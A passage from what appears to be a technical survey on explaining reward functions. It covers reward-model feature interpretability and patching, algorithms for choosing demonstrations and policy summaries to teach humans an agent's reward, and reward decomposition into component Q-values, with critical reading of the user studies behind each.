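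In SARM's published examples, some feature names fit their passages only loosely. The passages for "Ethical considerations" include a polite offer to answer further questions, and those for "Derogatory and offensive" include a mild joke about a bartender and advice on keeping a low profile. One sentence, about making a program modular and its code reusable, appears under both "Calculations and programming" and "General advice". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the features are not guaranteed to match human concepts.

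Another reason for caution is that the autoencoder learned its features from the original language model, but the layers below it kept changing during reward training. The feature descriptions come from the finished model, so they are current. But the evidence that each feature responds to one thing also has to come from the finished model, because its activations differ from those the autoencoder learned to separate.

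The concept names in a concept bottleneck are fixed in advance, but a score can come to measure more than its name describes. Because the network learns to predict concepts and preferences together, its verbosity score may include other information that helps predict preferences. A reader would then mistake the weight on verbosity for a penalty or reward on length alone. High accuracy on the concept labels limits this problem but does not rule it out.

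### Changing a feature to test its name

If a feature represents safety, changing it should affect the scores of safe answers and little else. Zhang and colleagues tested this with one feature, chosen because it was more active in preferred than in rejected answers to safety questions. They multiplied its weight by a constant and rescored RewardBench 2. Scores rose clearly for good answers to safety questions but hardly changed for other answers, including bad answers to the same questions.

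Part of this result is guaranteed because the score is a weighted sum, so changing a feature's weight must change the score of every response in which the feature is active and no others. The informative finding is that the feature was active mainly in the right answers. The researchers chose the feature by its activity rather than its description, so the test does not check whether GPT-4o named it accurately. A stronger test would take many features, predict from their names alone which responses should change, and count how often the predictions were right.

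Revel and colleagues used a small language model to rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different style, and kept the pairs whose labels for helpfulness and harmlessness stayed the same. The reward model ranked 74% of the pairs correctly before the rewrite and 71% after. The odds of a new mistake rose by a factor of 1.12 when the rejected conversation became more positive, and by a factor of 1.13 when the preferred one became less positive. Both effects are consistent with the regression's finding that the model rewarded positive sentiment.

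Eloquence had a weight of 0.81 in the regression, but changing it in the same test had no significant effect on the rankings. The sample of rewritten conversations may have been too small to show an effect. Alternatively, eloquent conversations may have scored well for some other reason, in which case the regression weight would be a misleading predictor of the effect of better prose.

Nadaf's library intervenes inside the network. It finds a direction in the activations for a concept such as confidence by comparing texts that differ in it, adds that direction to the activations, and measures the change in reward. Separately, it compares the scores of paired texts with and without a possible bias. The table shows three related results for the Skywork model. In the last column, a negative number means the model scored the biased text lower, and the size of the number is the difference relative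 to the spread.

| Direction added | Change in reward per unit | Related bias in the text | Effect of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | +1.00 | Sycophancy | −5.82 |
| Verbosity | +0.91 | Length | −1.13 |
| Confidence | +0.77 | Confidence | −2.08 |

The two methods give opposite results in every row. The comparison is rough, since agreement is not quite sycophancy and each text test used only two or three pairs. Nadaf warns against firm conclusions from such small samples. But adding "hedging" also raised the reward, by 0.71 per unit, although hedging is close to the opposite of confidence. This is a further sign that the directions do not mean what their names suggest. The six directions may share something that the model rewards, such as being part of a fluent answer.

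Nadaf takes the linear response to these additions as strong evidence that the Skywork model represents the concepts as directions. The response is weaker evidence that the directions are named correctly. For all six concepts, the change in reward was 2.8 to 3 times the direction's alignment with the reward weights. This is roughly what would happen if the added direction passed almost unchanged to the last layer, where its effect depends only on that alignment. In that case, the intervention only measures the alignment again and cannot show whether "confidence" is the right word for the direction.

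### When attribution and intervention disagree

Nadaf used activation patching to test whether the components with the largest contributions to the 64-part sum also have the largest causal effect on the reward. For each component in turn, the experimenter replaces its output on the preferred response with its output on the rejected one, runs the rest of the network again and records how much the reward changes. If contributions showed causal importance, ranking the components by contribution and by the effect of patching would give similar orders. The table gives the Spearman correlations between the two rankings.

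| Model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | +0.125 | +0.075 | −0.027 |

None of the correlations is strongly positive. The paper's caption lists three negative correlations and two significant ones, but the rows contain four negative correlations, three of which have p-values below 0.05. With the corrected counts, the disagreement between the rankings is slightly stronger. However, each correlation comes from a single pair of responses, so the experiment shows that the rankings can disagree but not how often they do.

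On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last MLP made the largest contribution, at 5.60 points, but replacing its output had almost no effect. Replacing the output of the first MLP changed the reward by 30.31 points. Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, because other paths can make up for a missing late component but the whole network depends on the early ones.

This explanation works for the early layers, because everything later builds on their output. It does not work for the last MLP, because its output goes straight to the reward weights apart from a final rescaling, and no later component can make up for the change. The last MLP may contribute about the same amount to both responses, so that swapping one output for the other changes little. Or the responses may have differed in length, and the swap may have missed the final position, which is the only one the reward weights use.

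The early effect is also suspiciously large. A single swap caused a 30-point change, while the two responses in the helpfulness pairs differed by only 6.4 points on average. Combining the first layer's output for one text with the rest of the calculation for another may have put the network into a state that no real text would produce. The library includes a version of patching that flags such states, but this comparison used the ordinary version.

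The disagreement is therefore a good reason not to treat a large contribution as a cause, but it does not show that patching ranks the components correctly. More pairs would help, especially pairs of equal length with a check for unnatural states. On one graphics processor, attribution takes about 10 seconds per pair and patching all 64 components takes about 30 minutes, so 100 pairs would take roughly two days.

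## Choosing which behaviour to show

A person who can't read the features of a reward model can still watch an agent that acts on it. But a delivery robot may make thousands of trips, and on most of them it takes a short, dry route. It would do that under almost any reward weights, so a viewer learns little about the reward from those trips. If the viewer has time for only a few recordings, the best ones to show depend on how the viewer will reason about them.

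### Best, worst and legible runs

The run with the highest total reward is the obvious one to show. Its main weakness is that it leaves out whatever the agent avoids. If the robot loses 50 points per collision, its best run probably contains no collisions, and a viewer can only guess at the penalty from how strongly the robot avoids crowds. The worst run would show a collision. Sanneman and Shah planned to show participants both the best and the worst run as a simple baseline.

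To show the worst run, the explainer has to set a time limit, because the delivery robot loses a point with every step and can always do worse by wandering for longer. Within that limit, the worst run would contain as many collisions as the robot could fit in, and it might not show how mud affects the reward.

An explainer can also look for the most legible run, the one that best reveals the robot's goal. Sanneman and Shah took this idea from a 2013 paper by Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa. Suppose two customers live four squares north of the depot, one three squares to the west and the other three squares to the east. If the robot is going to the western customer and starts with four steps north, an observer who knows that it takes shortest routes still gives each customer a 50% probability of being the goal. If it starts with a step west, the observer knows the goal at once. Both routes take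 the minimum seven steps and earn the same reward, so legibility is a good way to choose between them.

Choosing a run for what it shows can lower the robot's score. If the first square to the west were muddy, the robot would lose 3 points by starting that way. A viewer who assumed this was the robot's best run would identify the right goal but wrongly conclude that mud carries no penalty, because the route that starts north has the same number of steps and no mud.

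Behaviour chosen to communicate can also help a learner find the weights. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes an experiment in which people gave demonstrations and an algorithm inferred the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning could benefit when the people were trying to show the task instead of just doing it. An explainer should therefore judge a run by how confidently the viewer would infer both the right goal and the right weights from it.

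### Picking examples that narrow the weights

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, turned this idea into an algorithm. They assume that the viewer knows the features, has many possible lists of weights in mind, and revises their probabilities with Bayes' rule after each run:

P(w | runs) ∝ P(w) × P(run 1 | w) × … × P(run n | w)

Here P(run | w) is the probability the viewer would assign to that run if the weights were w. An exact viewer sets it to 1 if the run is the best possible one under w and 0 otherwise. This viewer rules out weights just as the inequalities from maps A and B did.

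The algorithm then chooses the situations in which to show the robot:

1. Draw a large sample of possible weights, including the true ones.
2. For each available situation, work out what the robot would do there and how the viewer's probabilities would change.
3. Add the situation that gives the true weights the highest probability.
4. Repeat until no situation raises that probability or the viewer has ten examples.

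Suppose a viewer of the delivery robot thinks that a mud square is as bad as 0.25, 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps, all equally likely. The right answer, 3, starts with a probability of 1/5. Map A alone rules out 0.25 and 1, which raises the probability to 1/3, while map B alone rules out only 5, which raises it to 1/4. If these are the only maps, the algorithm picks map A first and map B second, and the viewer is left with 2 and 3. To separate those, the explainer needs a map where the options are more evenly balanced, such as one where the robot takes five extra steps to avoid two mud squares. The robot would do that if a mud square were as bad as 3 steps, but not if it were as bad as 2.

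Adding one example at a time may miss the best set, but Huang and colleagues show that it comes close when the viewer starts with equal probabilities and eliminates weights outright. Brown and Niekum's algorithm, SCOT, lists the inequalities that the robot's full policy implies, then repeatedly adds the run that covers the most remaining inequalities until none remain.

### Viewers who infer approximately

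Real viewers can't tell the best possible run from one that is very slightly worse, so Huang and colleagues also modelled viewers who treat a list of weights as plausible as long as the run looks close to what those weights would produce. Closeness could mean a similar total reward, similar positions on the road, or the same general strategy, such as merging in front of another car instead of behind it. If the run was not close, the modelled viewer could either rule out the weights or only consider them less likely.

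They compared these models by teaching people the driving style of a simulated car. The car's reward depended on its acceleration, changes of speed, turning, and distances from its goal and the other car on the road. The algorithm could choose from 21,216 traffic situations. It chose only one for the exact viewer, because every other list of weights in the sample would have produced at least a slightly different path there. It chose more situations for the approximate viewers.

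After watching the examples, 161 participants saw six new situations and picked the car's path from four options in each. Each answer was scored by the participant's confidence from 1 to 7, counted as negative if the answer was wrong. The best results came from the model of a viewer who rules out any weights that would produce a run not close to the example, with closeness measured by position. People taught with its examples scored significantly higher than people taught with the single example for the exact viewer (p = 0.025). Most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one. The number of examples had almost no correlation with the scores (r = 0.03), so it does not explain the difference.

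The participants also made a mistake that none of these models predicts. If they had seen the car merge in front of another car but never behind one, they tended to think it always merged in front. In situations where it should merge behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merging. Someone who had seen the delivery robot only on map A might likewise decide it always goes round mud.

Huang and colleagues then made the algorithm add examples until every strategy appeared at least once. With this change, the best model's examples beat eight situations picked at random (p = 0.049). Neither the same model's examples without the change (p = 0.23) nor random examples that covered every strategy (p = 0.159) did significantly better than the eight random situations. The evidence is fairly weak, because Huang and colleagues had picked the best of several models by its results in the first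 experiment and did not correct for the number of comparisons. They also report a marginal overall benefit of coverage (F = 1.82, p = 0.07), but that F-value would give a p of about 0.18, so one of the figures is probably a misprint. Still, covering both strategies takes little effort and prevents a mistake that is easy to make.

### Alternatives the viewer has in mind

A run tells a viewer something only if they had thought the robot might do something else. In 2021 Lee and colleagues had adapted SCOT for human learners, partly by arranging demonstrations so that they became gradually harder, but it produced no significant gains in learning. Instead of trying every other action, their 2022 method predicts which alternatives the viewer will consider:

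1. Represent the viewer's beliefs as a region of possible weights. At first, the region might exclude only weights that reward extra steps.
2. Draw sample weights from the region, each standing for something the viewer might believe.
3. For every possible demonstration, work out what the robot would have done under each sample. These are the runs the viewer might have expected.
4. Compare the real run with each expected run, and turn each difference into an inequality.
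5. Show the demonstration whose inequalities shrink the region by the largest factor, then start again from the smaller region.

After map A, for instance, some viewers will think that mud is terrible and expect the robot to go round it on map B as well. When the robot goes straight through, these viewers can infer an upper limit on the penalty for mud.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on 216 people, four of whom they excluded as outliers. The participants learned about three simulated robots, including a delivery robot. They were told the features but had to infer the weights from five or seven demonstrations, and then predicted each robot's best route in six new environments. The experimenters rated a test as easier if more of the weights that a viewer might still believe in would give the right answer. Participants' performance matched these ratings well, with the best route given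 in 86% of easy tests, 71% of medium ones and 40% of hard ones.

The method had mixed results. Compared with demonstrations chosen by the older method, it raised success on hard tests from 37% to 44% but lowered it on easy tests from 90% to 83%, with no significant difference overall. Participants also rated the new demonstrations as more mentally demanding and replayed them slightly more often. By the end, every set of demonstrations had narrowed the weights to a region of the same size, so an ideal viewer would have learned as much from any of them. Lee and colleagues suspect that the first few demonstrations were too far from what people expected. The algorithm always picks the most informative demonstration, which may also be the hardest to understand.

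Lee and colleagues also tried introducing the features gradually, for example by teaching the trade-off between mud and steps before adding recharging stations. This made no difference, possibly because each robot had only three features.

### Testing the viewer during the lesson

All these methods choose their examples by predicting what the viewer has learned. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni checked that prediction by testing the viewer during teaching. After each short lesson, such as one on the upper and lower limits of the mud penalty, the viewer predicts the robot's route on a new map. If the viewer is wrong, they get a correction, another demonstration of the same point, and more tests until they get it right.

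The system has to revise its model of the viewer when the viewer answers wrongly. An exact model rules out the belief that mud is harmless once the viewer has seen map A, so it can't describe a person who saw map A and still believes this. The system instead keeps many possible beliefs, called particles, each with a weight. A demonstration doesn't change the weights of particles that agree with it, but it reduces the weights of the others, and the reduction is larger for particles that disagree more. A wrong answer can later restore a belief that had lost weight.

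Lee, Simmons and Admoni compared three kinds of teaching, with 68 people in each group. They measured regret, which is how much less reward a participant's predicted route would earn than the best route.

| Teaching | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations chosen in advance | 0.42 |
| Demonstrations, tests and corrections | 0.29 |
| The same with extra demonstrations and tests after mistakes | 0.24 |

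The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in every group. Participants given full teaching had 43% less regret than those given only demonstrations (p = 0.027), but the middle group did not differ significantly from either. Most of the benefit came from the harder of the two tasks, where full teaching cut regret from 0.62 to 0.33. In that task, a robot could fetch a skateboard to reduce the penalty for its later steps. Participants did not notice the benefit, since they rated their understanding of the robot about the same in all three groups. An explainer should therefore test viewers instead of asking whether they have understood.

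*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* changes the tests by showing participants a wrong route that they have to correct, as pupils do in some mathematics lessons. For the delivery robot, a good wrong route would be the long way round on map B, because a viewer who overestimates the mud penalty would expect it. The worst possible route would be a poor choice, since nobody would expect it. The thesis reports that seeing wrong runs and putting their reasoning into words helped participants remember the robot's policy.

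### Summaries of important moments

Policy summaries come from a different problem. Someone who has to decide whether to trust an agent wants to see how it behaves when a mistake would be expensive. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a state as the gap between its best and worst Q-values:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

If every action leads to about the same total, the state is unimportant. If one of them ruins the game, the state is important. The algorithm needs the agent's Q-values but no model of the viewer. With the settings from their experiments, it works as follows:

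1. Run 50 simulated games and compute the importance of each state as the agent reaches it.
2. Give the state a place in the summary if there are fewer than five clips, or if it is more important than the least important clip, which it then replaces.
3. Save a clip of 40 consecutive states, ending 10 states after the important one, so that the viewer sees what led up to it and what followed.
4. Let 50 states go by before considering another, so that clips don't overlap.

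The five most important states may all look alike, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state only with the most similar one in the summary and replaces that one if the new state is more important. A less important state can therefore stay in the summary if it shows something different.

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on agents that played a version of Pac-Man. After 200, 400 and 2,000 training games, the agents scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched summaries of two agents, without seeing the scores, and chose the one they wanted to play on their behalf. They earned a bonus for picking the better agent. The first experiment had 40 participants and the second had 48.

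The table gives odds ratios, which compare the odds of a correct choice under one kind of summary with the odds under another. For example, if 50% of choices were correct with one kind, an odds ratio of 2 in favour of the other would mean that 67% were correct with it.

| Comparison | Experiment | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS and the first clips of play | 1 | 12.09 |
| HIGHLIGHTS and random clips | 1 | 2.38 |
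| HIGHLIGHTS and random clips | 2 | 3.06 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and random clips | 2 | 5.15 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and HIGHLIGHTS, for the two weakest agents | 2 | 4.2 |

The first clips of play were especially misleading when people compared the weakest agent with the strongest. Amir and Amir think this was because the strongest took more risks early on, which looked like bad play. Diversity helped with the hardest comparison, where the summary of the weakest agent now included a clip of a ghost eating it. Confidence again did not track performance, as participants in the second experiment did much better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident.

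These are good results for judging an agent's skill, but they are not evidence about explaining rewards, because the participants had already learned the rules of the game, including what earned points, and passed a quiz on them. They had to judge how well each agent collected points. Sanneman and Shah still planned to use the same importance score to explain rewards. They would use it for policy summaries and to choose the states in which to show how much each reward component contributes to an action's value.

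### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, measure importance by how strongly the agent prefers some actions to others. They train agents to earn reward while acting as randomly as they can, so an agent becomes decisive only where its choice matters. The randomness of its choice in a state is the entropy:

H(s) = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

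where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a. States with low entropy are critical. Huang and colleagues also give a second definition, the best Q-value minus the average one. They found it more reliable in practice, because an agent can learn tricks that make its actions look random without changing what happens.

These measures can give different results from the one in HIGHLIGHTS. The table compares two squares on which a robot has four possible moves, assuming that the probability of each move is proportional to e raised to the power of its Q-value.

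| Square | Q-values | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bad move | 3, 3, 3, −4 | 7 | 1.75 | 1.59 bits |
| One good move | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.76 bits |

HIGHLIGHTS would show the first square, where the robot only has to avoid one blunder. The other two measures favour the second, where most moves are wrong. Amir and Amir acknowledge this weakness of their score, noting that when an agent has many actions, the worst one may be something it would never consider.

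In the main experiment on critical states, 60 people judged two simulated cars. One had trained for 10,000 rounds and crashed every 700 time steps on average. The other had trained for 3,000 rounds, crashed every 640 time steps and failed in some simple situations that the first car handled. Participants saw each car in ten critical states, in random states or in a one-minute recording. Only those who saw the critical states were significantly more willing to take control from the worse car than from the better one. They were also less willing than the other participants to take control from either car, so seeing these states helped them tell the cars apart but also increased their trust in the worse one.

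### When the important choice says little

Methods for teaching a reward and methods for revealing skill can choose quite different clips. Suppose a map D has a short route of 7 steps, 6 of them onto mud, and a detour of 10 dry steps. The short route totals 10 − 18 − 7 = −15 and the detour totals 10 − 10 = 0, so the robot takes the detour.

| Map | What the robot does at the fork | Importance | What this shows |
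|---|---|---|---|
| A | Takes 3 extra steps to avoid 2 mud squares | 3 | Mud costs at least 1.5 steps |
| B | Crosses 1 mud square to save 4 steps | 1 | Mud costs at most 4 steps |
| D | Takes 3 extra steps to avoid 6 mud squares | 15 | Mud costs at least 0.5 steps |

A summary showing only the most important choice would use map D, from which the viewer would learn less than from map A. With room for two clips, HIGHLIGHTS would show maps D and A. Map D would add nothing to map A, and the viewer would have no upper limit on the mud penalty. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would not fix this. If it measured similarity by the number of mud squares and extra steps, it would always keep map D, and the order in which the robot met the maps would decide whether the other clip showed map A or map B. Maps A and B, the pair that narrows the weights most, would never appear together. The measures based on entropy or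 the average Q-value rank these forks in the same order as HIGHLIGHTS, because each fork has only two options.

When there are two options, importance is how much better one is than the other under the true weights. If the difference is large, the robot would make the same choice under many other weights, so the choice rules out few of them. A choice between nearly equal options rules out more, because a small change in the weights would reverse it. The map where the robot takes five extra steps to avoid two mud squares has an importance of only 1, but it raises the lower limit on the mud penalty to 2.5 steps.

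However, a badly trained agent is also most likely to choose wrongly in near ties, since it gains little by getting them right. If the robot mistakenly went round on map B, a viewer who trusted it would conclude that mud is at least as bad as 4 steps. An explainer who wants to teach the reward should therefore check near ties against the reward function before showing them. Map D is more useful to a viewer who wants to know whether the robot is reliable, because a mistake there would lose 15 points.

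### Viewers who copy instead of inferring weights

Map D can also help a viewer who doesn't think about rewards and expects the robot to do what it did in the most similar situation. For this viewer, a clip of a large muddy field is useful even if it adds nothing to the inequalities, because it gives them an example to use for maps that look quite unlike A and B.

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, compared these two ways of reasoning. For viewers who infer a reward, they chose clips with a version of SCOT. For viewers who copy, they repeatedly added the state that left the fewest errors when they predicted the agent's action in each unseen state from similar states in the summary. They then tested both kinds of summary on both kinds of simulated viewer. With the summaries they later showed to people, simulated viewers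 predicted 67% to 100% of the agent's actions on the test questions when the summary suited their way of reasoning, and 11% to 33% when it did not.

With 147 human participants, the effect was smaller and appeared in only one of two tasks. In the first task, an agent chose HIV treatments based on six blood measurements, with the medical names disguised. Afterwards, 78% of participants described something like copying, such as looking for the most similar set of test results, and only one participant described inferring a goal. Participants who had seen the summary for copiers predicted 45% of the agent's actions correctly, compared with 33% for those who had seen the other summary and 25% expected from guessing.

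In the second task, the agent moved across a grid of coloured squares, and its reward depended on their colours. Participants were almost equally accurate with the two summaries, at 38% and 37%. When describing their reasoning, 27% of participants said they inferred a goal and 15% said they copied, while the rest gave descriptions too vague to classify. Those who inferred a goal predicted 66% of actions correctly, compared with 27% for those who copied. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* also found that participants whose reasoning resembled inverse reinforcement learning made the best predictions. Neither finding shows that people would do better if told to reason this way, because those who did may have been better at the task anyway.

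The answers also showed that some participants thought the agent on the grid was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that it went only by colour. Choosing between the two models would not solve this problem. All the selection methods that narrow the weights assume that the viewer has the right features in mind. If a viewer explains the robot's routes by something else, even the best pair of clips may strengthen the wrong idea. An explainer can check for this, as Lage and colleagues did, by asking viewers to predict a few actions and then asking how they decided.

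## Splitting the value of an action by reward component

Reward decomposition splits the Q-value of each action into named parts, such as the delivery robot's expected gain from the delivery and expected loss from mud, and usually displays them as a bar chart. Without these labels, a viewer watching a clip of the agent's behaviour has to guess which features the agent responds to.

### One Q-value for each component

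The method needs a reward function that is a sum of components:

R(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + R₂(s, a) + … + Rₙ(s, a)

For the delivery robot, the components are deliveries, mud and steps. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total of component i that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Expected totals add up, so

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

The agent still takes the action with the highest sum.

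Earlier researchers had split rewards like this mainly to speed up learning. Erwig, Fern and colleagues, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, used the split to explain programs that learn some of their decisions by reinforcement. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, then used it to explain why an agent prefers one action to another. They subtract the components of the rejected action from those of the chosen one. At the fork on map A, this gives:

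| | Delivery | Mud | Steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Way round | 10 | 0 | −7 | 3 |
| Short route | 10 | −6 | −4 | 0 |
| Difference | 0 | +6 | −3 | +3 |

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the bottom row a reward difference explanation. By going round, the robot loses 6 fewer points to mud and 3 more to extra steps. Apart from their signs, these are the same products of weight and difference used earlier to rank the features when the display had room for only two of them.

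### Why the components must share a policy

The component values predict the rewards the agent will actually receive only if they are all calculated for the same future behaviour. Suppose the robot stands one step before the fork on map A, and each value is calculated for the route that is best for that component alone. The delivery value is 10. The mud value is 0, because the way round is dry. The steps value is −5, because the short route takes five steps from here. These add up to 5, but no route is both dry and that short. The robot will go round, which gives 10, 0 and −8, for a total of 2.

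The mistake can also change what the robot does. If a side road led to the customer in six dry steps, it would be worth 4. The robot would not take it, because it expects 5 from the fork, but it would then receive only 2.

An earlier learning method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), makes this mistake. It updates each component towards the best future for that component alone:

rᵢ + γ maxₐ′ Qᵢ(s′, a′)

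Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent this way on a small grid with cliffs, gold and treasure. When it reached the square below the treasure, it kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode at once. The gold component still included expected reward from a later trip to the gold, and the treasure component included expected reward from a later trip to the treasure, so every move that delayed the ending looked better.

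Their own method first finds the action a⁺ with the highest sum over all components in the next state, and then updates every component towards the value of that action:

rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a⁺)

They proved that when the agent keeps a table of values, tries every action in every state often enough and uses suitable learning rates, each component converges to its correct value under the best policy. The proof does not cover neural networks. On the grid, the learned components came very close to the exact ones, while those from HRA stayed far off.

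The shared policy must also be the one the agent will follow in use. A method called SARSA learns the value of the agent's behaviour during training, which includes random exploratory moves. If the delivery robot sometimes bumped into people while exploring, its collision bar would stay negative even on quiet routes after exploration stopped.

### The smallest set of reasons

OpenAI's reward function for the video game *Dota 2* had more than ten components, including kills, deaths and net worth. To shorten an explanation with that many bars, Juozapaitis and colleagues defined the minimal sufficient explanation, which has a positive and a negative part:

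1. Add up the sizes of all the negative differences. This is the total disadvantage of the chosen action.
2. Take the positive differences, largest first, until their sum exceeds the total disadvantage. They form the positive part.
3. Leave out the smallest difference in the positive part and add up the rest.
4. Take the negative differences, largest first, until the sum of their sizes exceeds the figure from step 3. They form the negative part, which shows why the positive part needs all its reasons.

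On map A, the total disadvantage is 3. Mud alone gives an advantage of 6, which exceeds 3, so the positive part is mud. Leaving mud out gives 0 in step 3, and the 3 points for steps exceed 0, so the negative part is steps. The explanation is that the robot goes round because avoiding the mud outweighs the extra steps.

This shortens the explanation more when there are more components. Suppose a route has advantages of 4 for collisions, 3 for mud and 2 for gravel, and disadvantages of 5 for steps and 0.5 for grass. The total disadvantage is 5.5. Collisions alone do not outweigh it, but collisions and mud together give 7. Without mud, collisions would leave an advantage of only 4, which is less than the disadvantage of 5 for steps. The explanation therefore mentions collisions, mud and steps, and omits gravel and grass.

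A subset of features can lead a reader to predict the wrong route, as it did on map B. A minimal sufficient explanation avoids this for the choice it explains, because the advantages it lists outweigh all the disadvantages together, including those it omits. It may still mislead the reader about the next choice, where gravel might determine the best route.

Juozapaitis and colleagues also tried the method on *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft safely. When the spacecraft was near the landing pad, the minimal explanation consisted mainly of shaping rewards for low speed and for being close to the pad, which designers had added to make learning easier. The researchers had expected the crash penalty to matter most. Explanations made up mainly of shaping rewards were typical of the agent's decisions.

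This finding is worrying because potential-based shaping adds the same amount, −Φ(s), to the value of every action in a state, so it should cancel when we subtract one action's value from another's. If a shaping bar remains in the difference, either the shaping is not potential-based, and so may not be harmless, or the network has learned its value badly. Neither problem would be visible from total Q-values alone.

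### Between the two families

For a linear reward function, each component of a Q-value is a product:

Qᵢ(s, a) = wᵢ × μᵢ(s, a)

As before, wᵢ is the weight of feature i and μᵢ(s, a) is its expected total after the action. A list of weights shows wᵢ, and a demonstration shows an example of μᵢ(s, a). A reward bar shows only their product, so someone who sees −6 for mud cannot tell whether it comes from two squares at −3 each or one square at −6 without looking at the route.

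This supports Sanneman and Shah's decision to count reward decomposition as a policy-based technique. If engineers retrained the robot or moved the mud, the bars would change even though the weights stayed the same. But the bars are also labeled with the features, which a viewer of demonstrations would have to infer, and Qing and colleagues group the technique with methods that explain rewards. A list of weights or a recording on its own clearly belongs to one family, but an explanation can combine material from both. In that case, it is more useful to ask which of the two factors a person can recover from the explanation than which family it belongs to.

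### Reward bars in a strategy game

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested reward bars on 124 people, none of whom studied computer science or had taken an AI course. They built a simple strategy game in which an agent repeatedly chose which of four quadrants to attack. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself and its allies. Its Q-values had six components, such as damage to enemy forts and the destruction of towns.

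One group of participants saw reward bars, a second saw saliency maps of what the agent's network responded to, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's move, then saw the actual move and their group's explanation, if any. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions.

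Only the group with both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005). In the pooled groups, participants who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, did better than those who did not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave weaker evidence (p = 0.086). The bars seem to have helped, but the group with both explanations may account for much of the pooled effect.

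The two kinds of explanation drew attention to different things. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when close to death, 10 had seen saliency maps. Part of the reward bars' advantage may reflect the marking scheme, because maximising the score was one of four basic ideas that each earned a quarter of the marks, and a chart of expected points makes it fairly obvious.

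Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed that the agent seemed too afraid of harming its allies. The fault was real and came from training the agent with SARSA, which made its values include the penalties for random attacks on allies during training. The finished agent seemed never to attack an ally if it had another option, but many of its bars still showed a large penalty for doing so. People with no training in AI could spot this from the bars, which is probably the study's best evidence that decomposition reveals something useful.

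Predictions did not improve over the 14 decisions. At one of them, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong, and Anderson and colleagues think these participants needed to know how much the agent attended to its own health. At three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. Reading both explanations also added more time than the sum of what each added alone, and this group had 63% of the timeouts. More explanation helped people describe the agent afterwards, but sometimes made their predictions of its next move worse.

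### Choosing which decisions to explain

A set of bars explains a single decision. Mud outweighs steps on map A but not on map B, so a viewer who sees the bars for one map may draw the wrong conclusion about the other. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tried using HIGHLIGHTS, which picks states where the agent's action matters most, to choose which decisions to show.

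Two experiments used the same design. Participants saw states chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, with or without reward bars. The groups without bars watched short videos, while the groups with bars saw still images. For each pair of reward components, participants had to say which one the agent prioritized or whether it was indifferent.

The first experiment used four simulated cars on a motorway, with different rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-hand lane. "The Good Citizen", for example, received 8 for being in the right-hand lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speeding up. The second experiment used three versions of Pac-Man, each favouring either normal pills, power pills or the blue ghosts that Pac-Man can eat after a power pill. After exclusions, the first experiment had 127 participants and the second had 159.

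Reward bars helped in both experiments. With the cars, each group that saw bars did significantly better than each group that did not, with p-values between 0.014 and 0.018. With Pac-Man, all four comparisons gave p < 0.001. HIGHLIGHTS helped less. Without bars, it did better than random states for Pac-Man (p = 0.002) but not for the cars. With bars, it made no significant difference in either experiment.

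Septon and colleagues suggest that when an agent's preferences were close, HIGHLIGHTS did help people who saw bars. The table gives the share of correct answers for two such cases.

| Preference to identify | Random, no bars | HIGHLIGHTS, no bars | Random, bars | HIGHLIGHTS, bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car: speeding up (8 points) over changing lanes (5) | 18% | 26% | 44% | 55% |
| Pac-Man: blue ghosts over normal pills | 12% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

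This evidence is thin. Septon and colleagues picked out these cases after seeing the results, and for the car, the confidence intervals of the two groups that saw bars overlap. Each question had three possible answers, and on the Pac-Man question no group did better than the one-third accuracy expected from guessing.

The benefit of the bars is much better established, but the task favored them, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. Asking which component an agent prioritizes is close to asking which bar is longest, and for Pac-Man the researchers determined the right answers partly by looking at the agents' Q-values. The groups with bars also saw images instead of videos, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bars.

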